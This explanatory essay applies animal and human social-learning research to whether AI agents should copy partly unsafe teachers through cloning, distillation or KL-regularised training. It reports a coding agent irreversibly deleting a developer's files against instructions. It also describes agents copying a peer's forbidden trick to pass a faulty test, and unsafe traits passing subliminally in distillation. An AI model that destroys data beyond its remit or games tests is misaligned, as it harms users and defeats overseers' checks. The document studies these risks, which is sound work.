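# When a learning agent should stop imitating a partly unsafe teacher

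## What it means to copy a partly unsafe teacher

Social learning is learning from the behaviour of other agents, or from the products of that behaviour. Individual learning is finding things out by trying them oneself, at one's own risk. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of choosing between two untried restaurants. If friends report that one serves excellent food and the other is unsanitary, most people can use that report without having eaten at either.

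Copying saves a learner time and energy and spares it the dangers of experimenting, but it also passes on any faults in the behaviour. A partly unsafe teacher behaves usefully in most situations and harmfully in some. The learner knows this but may not know which situations are the harmful ones, so deciding when to copy is harder than with a teacher that is always right or always wrong. "Teacher" here means any agent whose behaviour the learner copies, whether an animal, a person, a dataset's author or another AI model, even if that agent doesn't intend to teach.

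### When, whom and what to copy

The biologist Kevin Laland argued in 2004 that indiscriminate copying is not beneficial, and that researchers should therefore ask when and whom animals copy. Rules that determine this are called social learning strategies. In *Social Learning Strategies*, a review that Laland co-wrote, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) consider when animals copy, whom they copy and what they copy.

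A "when" strategy makes copying depend on circumstances. Minnows, for example, rely more on what other fish do when the risk of predators is high, since exploring alone could kill them. With a "whom" strategy, the learner chooses a teacher by a trait such as age, rank or past success. Children learning a skill prefer to copy adults over other children, even when the other child appears to know more about the task. With a "what" strategy, the learner looks at the behaviour itself. Chimpanzees and sticklebacks, for instance, will adopt a way of feeding if it brings a better return than their own. Kendal and colleagues treat these strategies as biases that shape behaviour, not as fixed rules. One individual may use several at once without being aware of any of them.

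The strategies take little effort because they are rough, and learners who use them copy some harmful habits. An animal or person without the resources to check every habit adopts a mix that is good on the whole. Kendal and colleagues link this to children copying plainly useless steps and, more tentatively, to market crashes and the persistence of fake medical treatments.

In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2022) brought the framework to AI and criticized the field for mostly treating intelligence as the achievement of a solitary learner. This criticism fits reinforcement learning better than it fits language models, which are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

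### A teacher that sometimes deletes

An AI agent might learn how to look after an organisation's files from a teacher that handles most tasks well. The teacher finds duplicates, makes backups and archives old records, but now and then it deletes something that nobody can restore.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, deliberately built such teachers. Their agents could choose between destructive tools, such as one that deletes a file, and neutral ones that archive the file or flag it for review. The researchers chose deletion because it is irreversible, companies routinely give working agents the power to do it, and few tasks strictly require it.

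Something close to the example happened in September 2026. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported in TechRadar that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent completed the first ten of eleven recovery tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test area containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing the area, the agent followed the pointers and removed about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 of those were due for deletion anyway, but the other 48,218 were live work. The stored copies in Git, the version-control system that might have restored them, were lost too. Nobody has traced this accident to a teacher, but it shows that a long run of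 good work can precede an irreversible mistake.

### Three routes of inheritance

An AI agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an old log file, the policy might give an 80 percent probability to archiving it and 20 percent to deleting it. An agent can acquire a teacher's behaviour in three main ways.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to copy a teacher. Engineers record what the teacher did in each situation and train the policy to predict the recorded action, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. Training minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recordings, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The sum doesn't include what happened after the action, so a deletion that wiped out a year of accounts counts as much as a sensible backup.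 For language models, this training is usually called supervised fine-tuning, and Verma (2026) writes in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* that it "teaches form".

Cloning also has a weakness that does not come from the teacher. A small error can take the learner into a situation missing from the recordings, where it is likely to make another error. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. The clone of a partly unsafe teacher may therefore do damage where the teacher did none.

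Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or scores of a teacher model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among its benefits a cheaper model and access to abilities that a closed model reveals only through its behaviour. If the student sees only the teacher's actions, distillation is behaviour cloning with a model as the teacher. If the student sees the teacher's probabilities, it gets more information about the teacher's policy. Suppose the teacher has the 80/20 policy above and happens to archive the log file. A "hard label" records only that action, so it gives no sign that the teacher might have deleted the file. A "soft label" records the full set of probabilities, including the 20 percent for deletion, and the student learns to match them.

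How much a student copies from its teacher depends on what is measured. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 runs by a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 498 runs by a smaller coding model trained on that teacher's work. The student had the teacher's full vocabulary of actions, but even its successful runs shared only about a fifth of the teacher's tool signatures, the patterns in which the teacher used its tools. A student can evidently learn a delete command without learning the teacher's habits of using it, which is a safety problem if those habits included checking before deleting.

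The last of the three routes is reinforcement learning held near a reference model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. When the reward comes from a learned scoring model, the model being trained may exploit the scoring model's errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward for straying from a reference model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the fine-tuned model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ziegler and colleagues with adopting the method for language models in 2019. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports using such a penalty to train a trillion-parameter model.

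The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the definition, which for a policy π and a reference π_ref in situation s is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

with the sum running over all actions a. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Let the reference archive with probability 0.8 and delete with probability 0.2. A new policy that cuts deletion to 0.05 has a divergence of about 0.09 from the reference, using natural logarithms. One that never deletes has a divergence of 0.22. So the penalty charges the agent for losing a bad habit, just as it would for losing a good one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sketches a proof of the consequence: if the starting model had some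 chance of producing bad outputs, the policy that scores best under the penalty keeps some chance too.

The same penalty can protect a safe habit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a policy is penalized for making actions likely that were unlikely under the reference, and that it cannot adopt an action to which the reference gives zero probability. Whether the penalty helps or hurts depends on the reference's habits.

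Copying can also happen without training, when an agent reads what another has done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. Among agents that saw a teammate's trick marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Every model in these experiments had fixed weights, so the copying came entirely from what was in the agents' context.

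### Three meanings of "stop imitating"

The file agent could stop imitating its teacher entirely, discard everything it learned, and work out file maintenance by trial and error. It could stop only in some situations, for instance by following the teacher on backups and renaming but not on clearing out folders. Or it could drop only some of the teacher's behaviours, for instance by clearing folders as the teacher does but archiving files the teacher would delete.

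These decisions correspond to the biologists' questions of whom, when and what to copy, and they require different knowledge. To stop copying the teacher entirely, the agent needs only an overall judgement of the teacher, but it loses the good nine-tenths of the teacher's behaviour along with the bad. To stop only in some situations, the agent must recognise a dangerous situation before acting in it. That recognition was missing in the September accident because the 614 pointers looked like ordinary folders.

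Dropping single behaviours preserves the most of what the teacher does, provided the learner can tell the parts of a performance apart. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent that adapts a program to a new version of a library. The agent traces the failure, changes the code everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, reverses the change, makes a small local fix and runs all the tests. A student that copies the whole record learns to begin with the sweeping change. A better record would keep the diagnosis, the testing and the reversal. Such editing is harder for the file agent, because its teacher's worst act cannot be reversed and the record may therefore contain no recovery to learn from. The agent also cannot drop deletion altogether, because some files should be deleted, as 7,300 were in the developer's test area.

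### The price of a bad copy

A short inequality shows how rare the teacher's unsafe acts must be before copying is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the teacher's act is unsafe, b the gain from a good copy, L the loss from a bad one and v the value of learning alone. The agent should copy only if

(1 − q)b − qL > v.

The left side is the average result of copying. Rearranged, the condition is q < (b − v)/(b + L).

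Suppose a file task done well is worth 1, and the agent would average 0.6 by learning alone because it would be slow and would fail some tasks harmlessly. If a bad deletion is worth −10, copying is better than learning alone only when q is below 0.4/11, or 0.036, which is about one unsafe act in 28. If a bad deletion is worth −100, the limit falls to 0.4/101, just under 0.004, or roughly one act in 250. In that case, the agent would do better learning alone than copying a teacher that acts safely 99% of the time.

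The September session, with ten good tasks and one disaster, would give q = 1/11. At L = 10, the ten gains cancel the one loss, so copying has no net value. But the session became news because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often such agents fail.

The first thing missing from the inequality is a way to know q. Ten clean tasks in a row are weak evidence that q is low. If the tasks are independent and equally risky, a teacher with q as high as 0.26 would still produce such a run one time in twenty. To rule out values above 0.036 with the same confidence, the agent would need to see 81 clean tasks, or about 755 for the stricter limit. Checking a copy before keeping it can partly make up for not knowing q, but only where the check itself does no damage.

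A single q also hides differences between situations. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are routine and carry no risk, while the tenth is a clear-out in which the teacher's act is unsafe 30 percent of the time. The average q is then 0.03, which passes the test at L = 10, and copying everywhere yields an average of 0.67 per task. But copying on the clear-outs alone yields −2.3. An agent that copied the routine work and learned the clear-outs for itself would average 0.96. The overall test correctly rules out leaving the teacher altogether, but it omits this much better option.

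The figure of 0.6 assumes that learning alone is safe, but an agent experimenting with real files may delete the wrong ones too. If p is the chance that its own attempt causes the loss L, and c is the smaller loss from extra time and harmless failures, the condition for copying becomes q < p + c/(b + L). With p = 0 and c = 0.4, this gives the same limits as above. With p = 0.02 and L = 100, the limit rises from 0.004 to 0.024 because learning alone is now dangerous too, as it is for the minnows. Meeting this condition only makes copying better than learning alone, not good in itself. A teacher with q = 0.02 now meets it, but copying that teacher gives an average result of −1.02, compared with −1.42 for learning alone. If leaving the file untouched loses nothing, the agent should do that instead.

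## Models of when copying pays

The inequality above treats q, the chance that the teacher's act is unsafe, as a fixed number. But a teacher that learned its habits by copying may be repeating something that stopped being safe long ago, and q then depends on how recently anyone checked whether the act was safe. Anthropologists and biologists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, mostly to explain why animals and people copy at all.

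### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, gave the example of a rat that finds more to eat by sampling new foods but sometimes swallows poison. Copying an elder's diet would lower that risk, but the rat would miss the new foods. Rogers then modelled an imaginary species in which some individuals learn for themselves and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation.

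In a simplified version of his model, behaviour that suits the current environment is worth 1 and any other behaviour is worth 0. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but loses c by learning it, which leaves 1 − c. A copier has no such loss. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and a change makes the old behaviour worthless.

Let x be the share of copiers and a the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the individual it copied was right and the environment has not changed since. In the previous generation, the individual learners (a share 1 − x) were all right, and the copiers (a share x) were right with probability a. Once a has settled, therefore,

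a = (1 − u)[(1 − x) + xa], which gives a = (1 − u)(1 − x) / [1 − x(1 − u)].

When copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy someone who has just checked the environment, so a is close to 1 − u. As copying spreads, a falls, and it reaches 0 when everyone copies because nobody is checking the environment. If u is smaller than c, the first copiers earn more than individual learners, so natural selection makes copying more common until the two earn the same, at a = 1 − c. The share of copiers is then (c − u)/[c(1 − u)].

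With c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, learning alone is worth 0.6, as it is for the file agent, and the first copiers earn 0.9. Copiers earn 0.82 when half the population copies and 0.6 when five-sixths of it does. At that point everyone earns 1 − c, the same as if nobody copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox. Copying takes little effort, but it displaces the individual learners whose discoveries make copying useful.

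Rogers listed features missing from his model that might make human culture beneficial. In the model, for instance, learners never improve what they copy, and they don't choose how to learn based on the quality of the information available. He also calculated how slowly the environment must change for heavy copying and well-adapted behaviour to coexist. For 90 percent of the population to copy while behaviour keeps a correlation of 0.9 with the environment, changes must come 162 generations apart on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

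Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where they could copy their neighbours. Copying could spread even while it lowered average fitness below that of individual learners, so widespread copying is poor evidence that copying is beneficial.

### Copying first, then checking

One solution is for the same individual to use both kinds of learning. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds a learner that copies first and learns alone only if the copy proves unsatisfactory. In its model, this critical social learner always does better than a pure copier and usually does better than a pure individual learner. Once common, it also resists replacement by the other types unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than learning alone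 does.

The condition for critical social learning to pay is easy to derive in Rogers' terms. Suppose that a check costs k and is never wrong. The critical learner always ends up with the right behaviour, but it pays for the check every time and for individual learning whenever the copy was bad. It earns

1 − k − (1 − a)c.

This payoff is higher than an individual learner's 1 − c if k < ac, so checking must reduce the payoff by less than the learning it saves on average. It is higher than a blind copier's a if k < (1 − a)(1 − c), so checking must also reduce the payoff by less than it recovers from bad copies on average. At Rogers' equilibrium, where a = 1 − c, both conditions become k < c(1 − c). For c = 0.4, checking gives a higher payoff than either alternative if k is below 0.24.

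*Rogers paradox a solution* simulated populations of 1,000 for 200 generations, with a large penalty for individual learning and a one-in-five chance of environmental change per generation. Critical learners displaced almost everyone else and did better than a population of individual learners would have. The simulation assumed that learners could tell without penalty whether a copy was right.

Real checks cost something and miss some errors. Suppose that the file agent's teacher acts unsafely with probability q = 0.05, a bad deletion is worth −10, and a check costs 0.05 and catches a share d = 0.9 of unsafe acts. When the check catches one, the agent goes back to learning alone, which is worth v = 0.6. In the notation of the earlier inequality, the value is

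(1 − q)b + q[dv − (1 − d)L] − k.

Good copies contribute 0.95, and the unsafe acts that the check catches contribute 0.045 × 0.6, or 0.027. The unsafe acts that it misses subtract 0.05, and checking subtracts another 0.05. The total is about 0.88, compared with 0.45 for blind copying and 0.6 for learning alone. An agent should therefore keep copying if it can check, and otherwise learn alone.

The check also widens the range of teachers worth copying, raising the limit on q below which copying is better than learning alone from 0.036 to about 0.24. False alarms reduce the gain only slightly, because the agent still does the tasks affected, but more slowly. If the check also rejected a tenth of the good copies, the value would fall to 0.84.

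All this assumes the agent checks before it does any damage. The file agent could list everything a command would remove and see where each pointer leads. Deleting a folder and waiting for complaints would reveal the same fault, but only after the files were gone.

Rendell and colleagues also studied the opposite order, in which a "conditional social learner" tries for itself first and copies only if that fails. This strategy also resolved the paradox, although blind copying beat both strategies under some conditions. The order matters more than it does in their model when a learner's own experiments are dangerous, because the conditional social learner takes its risks before it copies anyone.

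### Copying the majority or the most successful

Rogers' copiers choose their teachers at random, but most animals and people are more selective. A conformist learner favours common behaviour. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* uses a strict version, in which the learner copies an agent only if more than half of the others share that agent's behaviour. A payoff-biased learner copies whoever is doing best.

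Suppose seven file agents in ten delete old logs and the other three back them up first. A learner that copies one agent at random will learn to make backups 30 percent of the time, while one that always copies the majority never will. If the proportions were reversed, copying the majority would remove the dangerous habit. Conformity therefore protects a learner from rare faults but spreads common ones. For the same reason, agreement among several AI models is limited evidence that a behavior is safe.

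Payoff bias, or copying the most successful individual, fails when success is hard to judge. In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021) simulated populations choosing between two options with random rewards, and swapped the rewards halfway through. Payoff bias led to the quickest recovery after the swap. But when the two options' rewards overlapped heavily, conformists, who copy the majority, earned more, because the individual with the highest reward was often just lucky. Rare harm creates the same problem and makes it more dangerous. A file agent that skips backups will finish sooner than agents that make them, and will look like the best teacher until its first serious loss.

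A computer tournament tested a much wider range of strategies. According to Science News, 104 teams entered programs that controlled simulated individuals in an unpredictable world. NEJM Clinician reports that in each round, a program could "innovate" by trying one of 100 possible behaviours and learning its payoff, "exploit" a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff, or "observe" what another individual was exploiting. The payoffs varied over time, so old knowledge could lose its value.

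Rendell, Boyd and colleagues reported in *Why Copy Others?* (2010) that the successful programs relied heavily on copying, even when observing took no less effort than innovating. Most theorists had expected a mixture of copying and innovation to win. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observation and weighted information by its age. Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, told Science News, "There's no balance, no mix of asocial and social learning."

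The tournament result does not necessarily refute Rogers, because the copiers in the tournament had better behaviour to copy. Individuals usually performed the most profitable behaviour they knew, so they had already dropped their failures by the time others observed them. A partly unsafe teacher filters its behaviour in this way only if it notices the harm it causes and is itself worse off as a result. An agent that deletes someone else's files may neither notice the harm nor be worse off, and a full recording of its work includes its failures as well as its successes.

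*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament in which programs could also improve what they knew. This favoured blind copying even more. However, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that volunteers in laboratory experiments copy less than would maximise their payoff.

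### Language models that learn from earlier models

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applied Rogers' reasoning to language models trained partly on the output of earlier models. Each generation learns from a mixture of new text written by people and text sampled from the previous model.

Let K be the share of facts that a generation knows. Le's recursion is

K(next) = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)K.

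Here φ is the chance that the fresh text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copied text passes it on intact, and u is again the chance that the world has changed. A model contains a current fact if the fresh text supplies it, or if the previous model contained it, the copy preserved it, and it is still true. Over successive generations, the share of current facts that a model contains settles at φ/[1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)]. With φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.9, that share is 81 percent in a fixed world and 60 percent if a fifth of the facts change each generation. With no fresh text, it eventually falls to zero.

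A second equation tracks Z, the share of facts for which the model holds an answer that used to be true:

Z(next) = (1 − φ)σ(uK + Z).

The two equations separate the knowledge a model loses through imperfect copying from the knowledge that becomes outdated as the world changes. Le observed loss from imperfect copying in a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of learning only from its own output, the model had lost four-fifths of its rare words. With 30 percent fresh text, it kept three-quarters of them.

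To study outdated answers, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and described them in sentences built from 16 templates. Some people appeared hundreds of times in the training text and others about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u. Le trained lineages of OPT-125m, a small language model, for ten generations. "Restarted" lineages went back to the original pretrained weights each time, while "inherited" lineages continued from the previous generation's weights. With 30 percent fresh text, Le measured these shares of right and stale answers over the last five generations:

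| Chance that a person moves, per generation | Restarted: right | Restarted: stale | Inherited: right | Inherited: stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

A lineage trained only on fresh text stayed near 53 percent right at every rate of change. Inherited weights therefore helped a great deal in a fixed world, where they beat fresh text, but lost most of that advantage as the world changed faster. Le concludes that inherited weights carry outdated facts forward. However, the ratio of stale to right answers in the table is nearly the same in both designs, at 0.67 and 0.75 in the fastest-changing world, which suggests that inherited models mainly retain more of both. They still give more than twice as many stale answers, so they are the more dangerous choice if each stale answer does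 serious harm.

The recursion worked well for restarted lineages. With φ and σ fitted in the fixed world, Le predicted the accuracy for moderately common facts in changing worlds with an average error of 0.023. The recursion did not work for the most frequently mentioned people, or for inherited lineages, whose weights do not lose information at a fixed rate.

Le then considered where fresh text comes from, since the people who write it may ask an AI instead of finding things out themselves. In a further mathematical model, finding something out lowers a person's payoff by c, while asking the AI doesn't lower it. People switch to whichever has the higher payoff until the AI's accuracy falls to 1 − c, so with c = 0.3 the average payoff returns to 0.70, the same as before the AI existed. If people can check the AI's answers, which lowers their payoff by 0.05, and find out for themselves when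 an answer is wrong, the payoff settles at 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93.

Not everyone checks at that point, because as more people do, the text they write improves the next model and checking becomes less worthwhile for the rest. The mixture is stable because checking becomes more worthwhile again when fewer people do it. The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same learning cost. When Le let this cost vary between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff with the AI was 0.84 even without checks, and the gains went to the people for whom learning was hardest. Le tested the effect of checking only in simulations, without real users or trained models, and assumed that a check never misses an error.

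Developers usually filter model-written text before training on it, and Le classified their filters as social learning strategies. A conformist filter keeps text that resembles what the system already has, such as the sentences a model assigns the highest probability. A payoff-biased filter keeps the text that scores best, for example under a reward model. A critical filter tests each item against the world, for example by keeping a model's reasoning only if it reaches a verified answer.

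Le tested only conformist filters, apart from two comparisons that kept a random half of the text or favoured rare words. In OPT-125m, keeping the likeliest half of the text left 5 percent of the original rare words after ten generations, compared with 57 percent for a random half. Favouring rare words in the simpler word-prediction model kept more of them, but it also kept the errors around them and made the model worse at predicting human text.

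The case for critical filters therefore depends on other researchers' work, and Le cites evidence that payoff-biased filters narrow a model's output. If safe habits behave like rare words, a conformist filter could remove the occasional backup or double-check that makes a teacher's work safe. A student can also pick up unsafe traits even when a filter removes every visibly bad example, because distillation can pass on a trait through data that look harmless.

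### People who can overrule an AI

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone or from an AI that learned from all of them. Learning alone succeeded about 63 percent of the time after costs. In the long run, about 58 percent of the population had the right behaviour, whether or not the AI was available.

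The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the AI became unavailable whenever its expected value was below that of learning alone. This greatly reduced reliance on the AI but left the population's long-run success unchanged. In the other, called critical social learning, people checked the AI's answer and learned alone if it was wrong. The population did better, though the gain was smaller in a fast-changing world. A rough calculation shows why checking helps. If the AI is right 58 percent of the time, and people who reject its answer then succeed alone 63 percent of the time, a person ends up right with probability 1 − 0.42 × 0.37, or about 0.84. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, which improves its answers.

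Judging a teacher overall thus helped the population less than judging each thing it taught. But more detailed advice about teachers can help. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) added several AI systems to the simulation, along with a coordinating program that tracked how well each possible teacher performed. The program directed every learner to the best available source, which raised long-run success from 0.578 to 0.926.

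People are not good at deciding unaided when to hand a problem to someone else. Bhatt and colleagues had participants solve mathematics problems, any of which they could hand to a person or an AI. Participants were right 58 percent of the time, slightly less than the 60 percent for a separate group working without help. Suggestions about whom to use raised the figure to 61 percent. It rose to 65 percent when the researchers also made participants hand over the next problem of the same kind after a mistake.

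People who reject an AI's answer also need to be able to learn without the AI. Collins and colleagues ran a version of their model in which each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth. The benefits of critical learning shrank, because people who rejected a bad answer were less able to learn on their own. A student model that learned everything from one teacher might have the same problem when a check indicates that it should stop imitating that teacher.

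### When an error cannot be undone

In all these models, an error means that an individual misses a payoff. A wrong answer in Le's model earns nothing. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, the wrong behaviour lowers an individual's chance of surviving each step from 0.93 to 0.85, and new individuals replace the dead before the next step. These assumptions are reasonable for a large population in which individuals fail separately, but poor for an agent in charge of the only copy of someone's files.

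Adding a large loss to Rogers' model does not remove the paradox. If a bad copy is worth −L instead of 0, copying stops spreading when the chance of a bad copy reaches c/(1 + L). With c = 0.4 and L = 10, that is 0.036, the same limit as in the file agent's inequality. In a world that changes once in a hundred generations, the loss lowers the share of copiers from 98 to 73 percent. The average payoff is still 0.6, but about one individual in 38 now commits a harmful act each generation. A species can withstand that, but if all the individuals worked on one shared file store, each harmful act would damage everyone, and an average over separate individuals would no longer describe the outcome.

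The agent also needs a much better check when losses are large. The check that made copying worth 0.88 at L = 10 makes it worth only 0.43 at L = 100, less than the 0.6 from learning alone. For copying to be better than learning alone, the check would have to catch more than 93 percent of unsafe acts at L = 100 and more than 99.3 percent at L = 1,000. Reducing the resources the check uses hardly helps, since even a check that used none and caught 90 percent would make copying worth only 0.48 at L = 100.

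The risk grows over repeated tasks. With q = 0.05 and a check that catches 90 percent of unsafe acts, one gets through every 200 tasks on average, so the chance of at least one in 100 independent tasks is 39 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the check would have to catch about 99.8 percent. If one such act ends the work, the agent also loses the value of all remaining tasks, a loss that the average per task does not include.

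When a copied behavior fails their check, critical social learners experiment for themselves, which can be as dangerous as the behavior they rejected. None of these models includes an option to abstain.

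## Using outcomes to decide when to leave the teacher

A critical social learner needs to tell when copying has failed, and the most direct evidence is the outcome of the copied behaviour. In 1998 the economist Karl Schlag worked out which rules for comparing payoffs would lead a population to the best behaviour over repeated rounds of learning. Vale, Flynn and colleagues (2017) tested three of his rules in *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*.

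Here x is the teacher's average payoff and y is the learner's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The file agent averages 0.6 alone. The last two columns show how strongly each rule would draw the file agent towards a teacher that averages 0.95, and towards one whose unsafe acts lower its average to 0.45.

| Rule | Tendency to copy rises with | Teacher averages 0.95 | Teacher averages 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
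| Proportional imitation | x − y, or 0 if that is negative | 0.35 | 0 |
| Proportional observation | x | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Proportional reservation | 1 − y | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only an agent using proportional imitation rejects the worse teacher. The other rules still work for a population, because over many rounds its members adopt good behaviour more often than bad, or abandon bad behaviour more often than good. An agent with one teacher and one set of files may not get that many rounds.

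### Animals that compare payoffs

Nine-spined sticklebacks are small fish that can judge a feeding place by watching others eat there. In *Nine-spined sticklebacks deploy a hill-climbing social learning strategy*, Kendal, Rendell and colleagues (2009) trained wild-caught fish in a tank with a feeder at each end. Over 18 sessions, one feeder delivered food an average of 5.11 times per session and the other 2.89 times. Fish that had learned to prefer the rich feeder then watched two groups of three fish feeding, with the rich and poor ends swapped. The observers couldn't see the food, so they had to judge from the others' pecking. The group at the formerly poor feeder received four, six or eight deliveries, depending on the condition, and the group at the other end always received four fewer. The researchers then removed the demonstrators and the food and recorded where each observer went.

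A fish that compared payoffs would switch feeders after seeing six or eight deliveries but not four, because it was used to 5.11. The reported test statistics imply that 18 of the 25 fish shown eight deliveries went first to the newly rich feeder. Half of the 26 fish shown six did the same, as did about half of the 25 shown four and only six of the 25 that saw no demonstration. Copying was therefore most common when the demonstrators got much more food than the observer had, but some fish copied demonstrators that got less. Fish shown four deliveries saw food arrive at only one feeder, and Kendal and colleagues suggest that this clear signal led some of them to copy regardless of the payoff.

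All the fish had the same training, so the experiment could not distinguish proportional imitation from proportional observation. Pike, Kendal and colleagues (2010), in *Learning by proportional observation in a species of fish*, concluded that the fish use proportional observation, meaning that they respond to how well a demonstrator is doing, whether or not they are doing better themselves. A file agent with this rule would keep copying a fairly successful teacher long after it started to outperform that teacher.

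Vale and colleagues tested 69 captive chimpanzees and 90 children aged four and five with tokens they could exchange for rewards. Chimpanzees received one piece of carrot for a poor token and four pieces of apple for a good one, while children received stickers. In the main experiment, with 51 children and 45 chimpanzees, each group first learned the value of one token. The group then watched a trained member exchange a different token, after which everyone could use both.

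The children were most likely to adopt the demonstrated token when their own brought a poor reward and the new one brought a good reward, as proportional imitation predicts. The chimpanzees' choices depended on their own earlier reward, and the demonstrator's reward had no clear effect, as proportional reservation predicts. These results are tentative because, for both species, a statistical model that included the rewards predicted choices no better than one without them, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between the species.

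If chimpanzees do learn this way, they abandon a habit when they are dissatisfied with it. This would protect a learner from a teacher's faults only when those faults hurt the learner itself. It would not prevent harm to someone else, such as when an agent deletes its user's files and is still rewarded for tidying the folder.

Wild animals also seem to use payoffs, along with other information. Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021), in *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, gave two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa peanuts in their shells, without training any demonstrators. The monkeys invented three techniques: cracking the shell by hand, biting it from the top and biting it from the side. In the group that took more interest, 25 monkeys opened 2,104 peanuts, nearly four-fifths of them by biting the side, and failed on another 1,401 attempts.

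The researchers then compared statistical models of how each monkey chose its technique. The model with only individual learning predicted the choices worst. Of the models with a single social strategy, a bias towards the technique with the highest observed payoff did best, followed by a bias towards high-ranking monkeys. A model combining several strategies did better than any single-strategy model. Peanuts suit payoff-biased learning well because nearby monkeys can see immediately whether a technique has opened the shell.

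### Guppies that know a better route

A learner may discover that the teacher's way is worse and follow it anyway. Laland and Williams (1998), in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, trained small groups of guppies to reach a feeder by either a short route or a long, tiring one. They then replaced the trained fish with untrained ones, one each day for a week, according to Kendal, Coolen and Laland in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*. Three days after the last trained fish was removed, groups founded by long-route fish still often took the long route. Untrained fish that swam with long-route founders also took longer to learn the short route than fish foraging alone.

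Bates and Chappell (2002), in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy*, repeated the experiment and also tested each untrained fish alone. The fish took the long route significantly more often than chance when in a group, but the same fish tended to take the short one when alone. They had learned the better route but weren't using it in company, so taking the long route was not a failure to learn from outcomes.

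The guppies probably stayed with the group because a guppy swimming alone is easier for a predator to catch. If so, the long route was worse only in the energy it used, and the fish were right to stay with the group. They took the short route when alone and the long one in company, so testing them in only one setting would give a misleading picture of what they had learned. Similarly, an AI agent that avoids its teacher's bad habit when tested alone might return to it among other agents.

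### Rats that blamed the food

Experiments on rats can directly test whether a bad outcome reduces trust in the teacher. A rat that meets another rat that has just eaten a new food will usually prefer that food later. It learns from the smell of the food combined with carbon disulphide, a compound in the other rat's breath. Agee and Monfils (2018), in *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration on acquisition*, arranged for rats to have a bad outcome after following what they had learned this way.

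They first checked the basic effect with 16 observers. The six that spent half an hour with a demonstrator showed a significant preference for its food, while the ten that spent 15 minutes did not. The later experiments therefore used half an hour.

To test trust in a particular demonstrator, researchers housed 72 male rats in groups of one observer and two demonstrators. One demonstrator ate chow flavoured with anise and met the observer, which then had an hour to eat the same food. The researchers then injected the observer with either harmless saline or lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Two days later they repeated the procedure with the other demonstrator and a marjoram flavour. Nine observers became ill after following the first demonstrator, nine became ill after following the second, and the other six received only saline.

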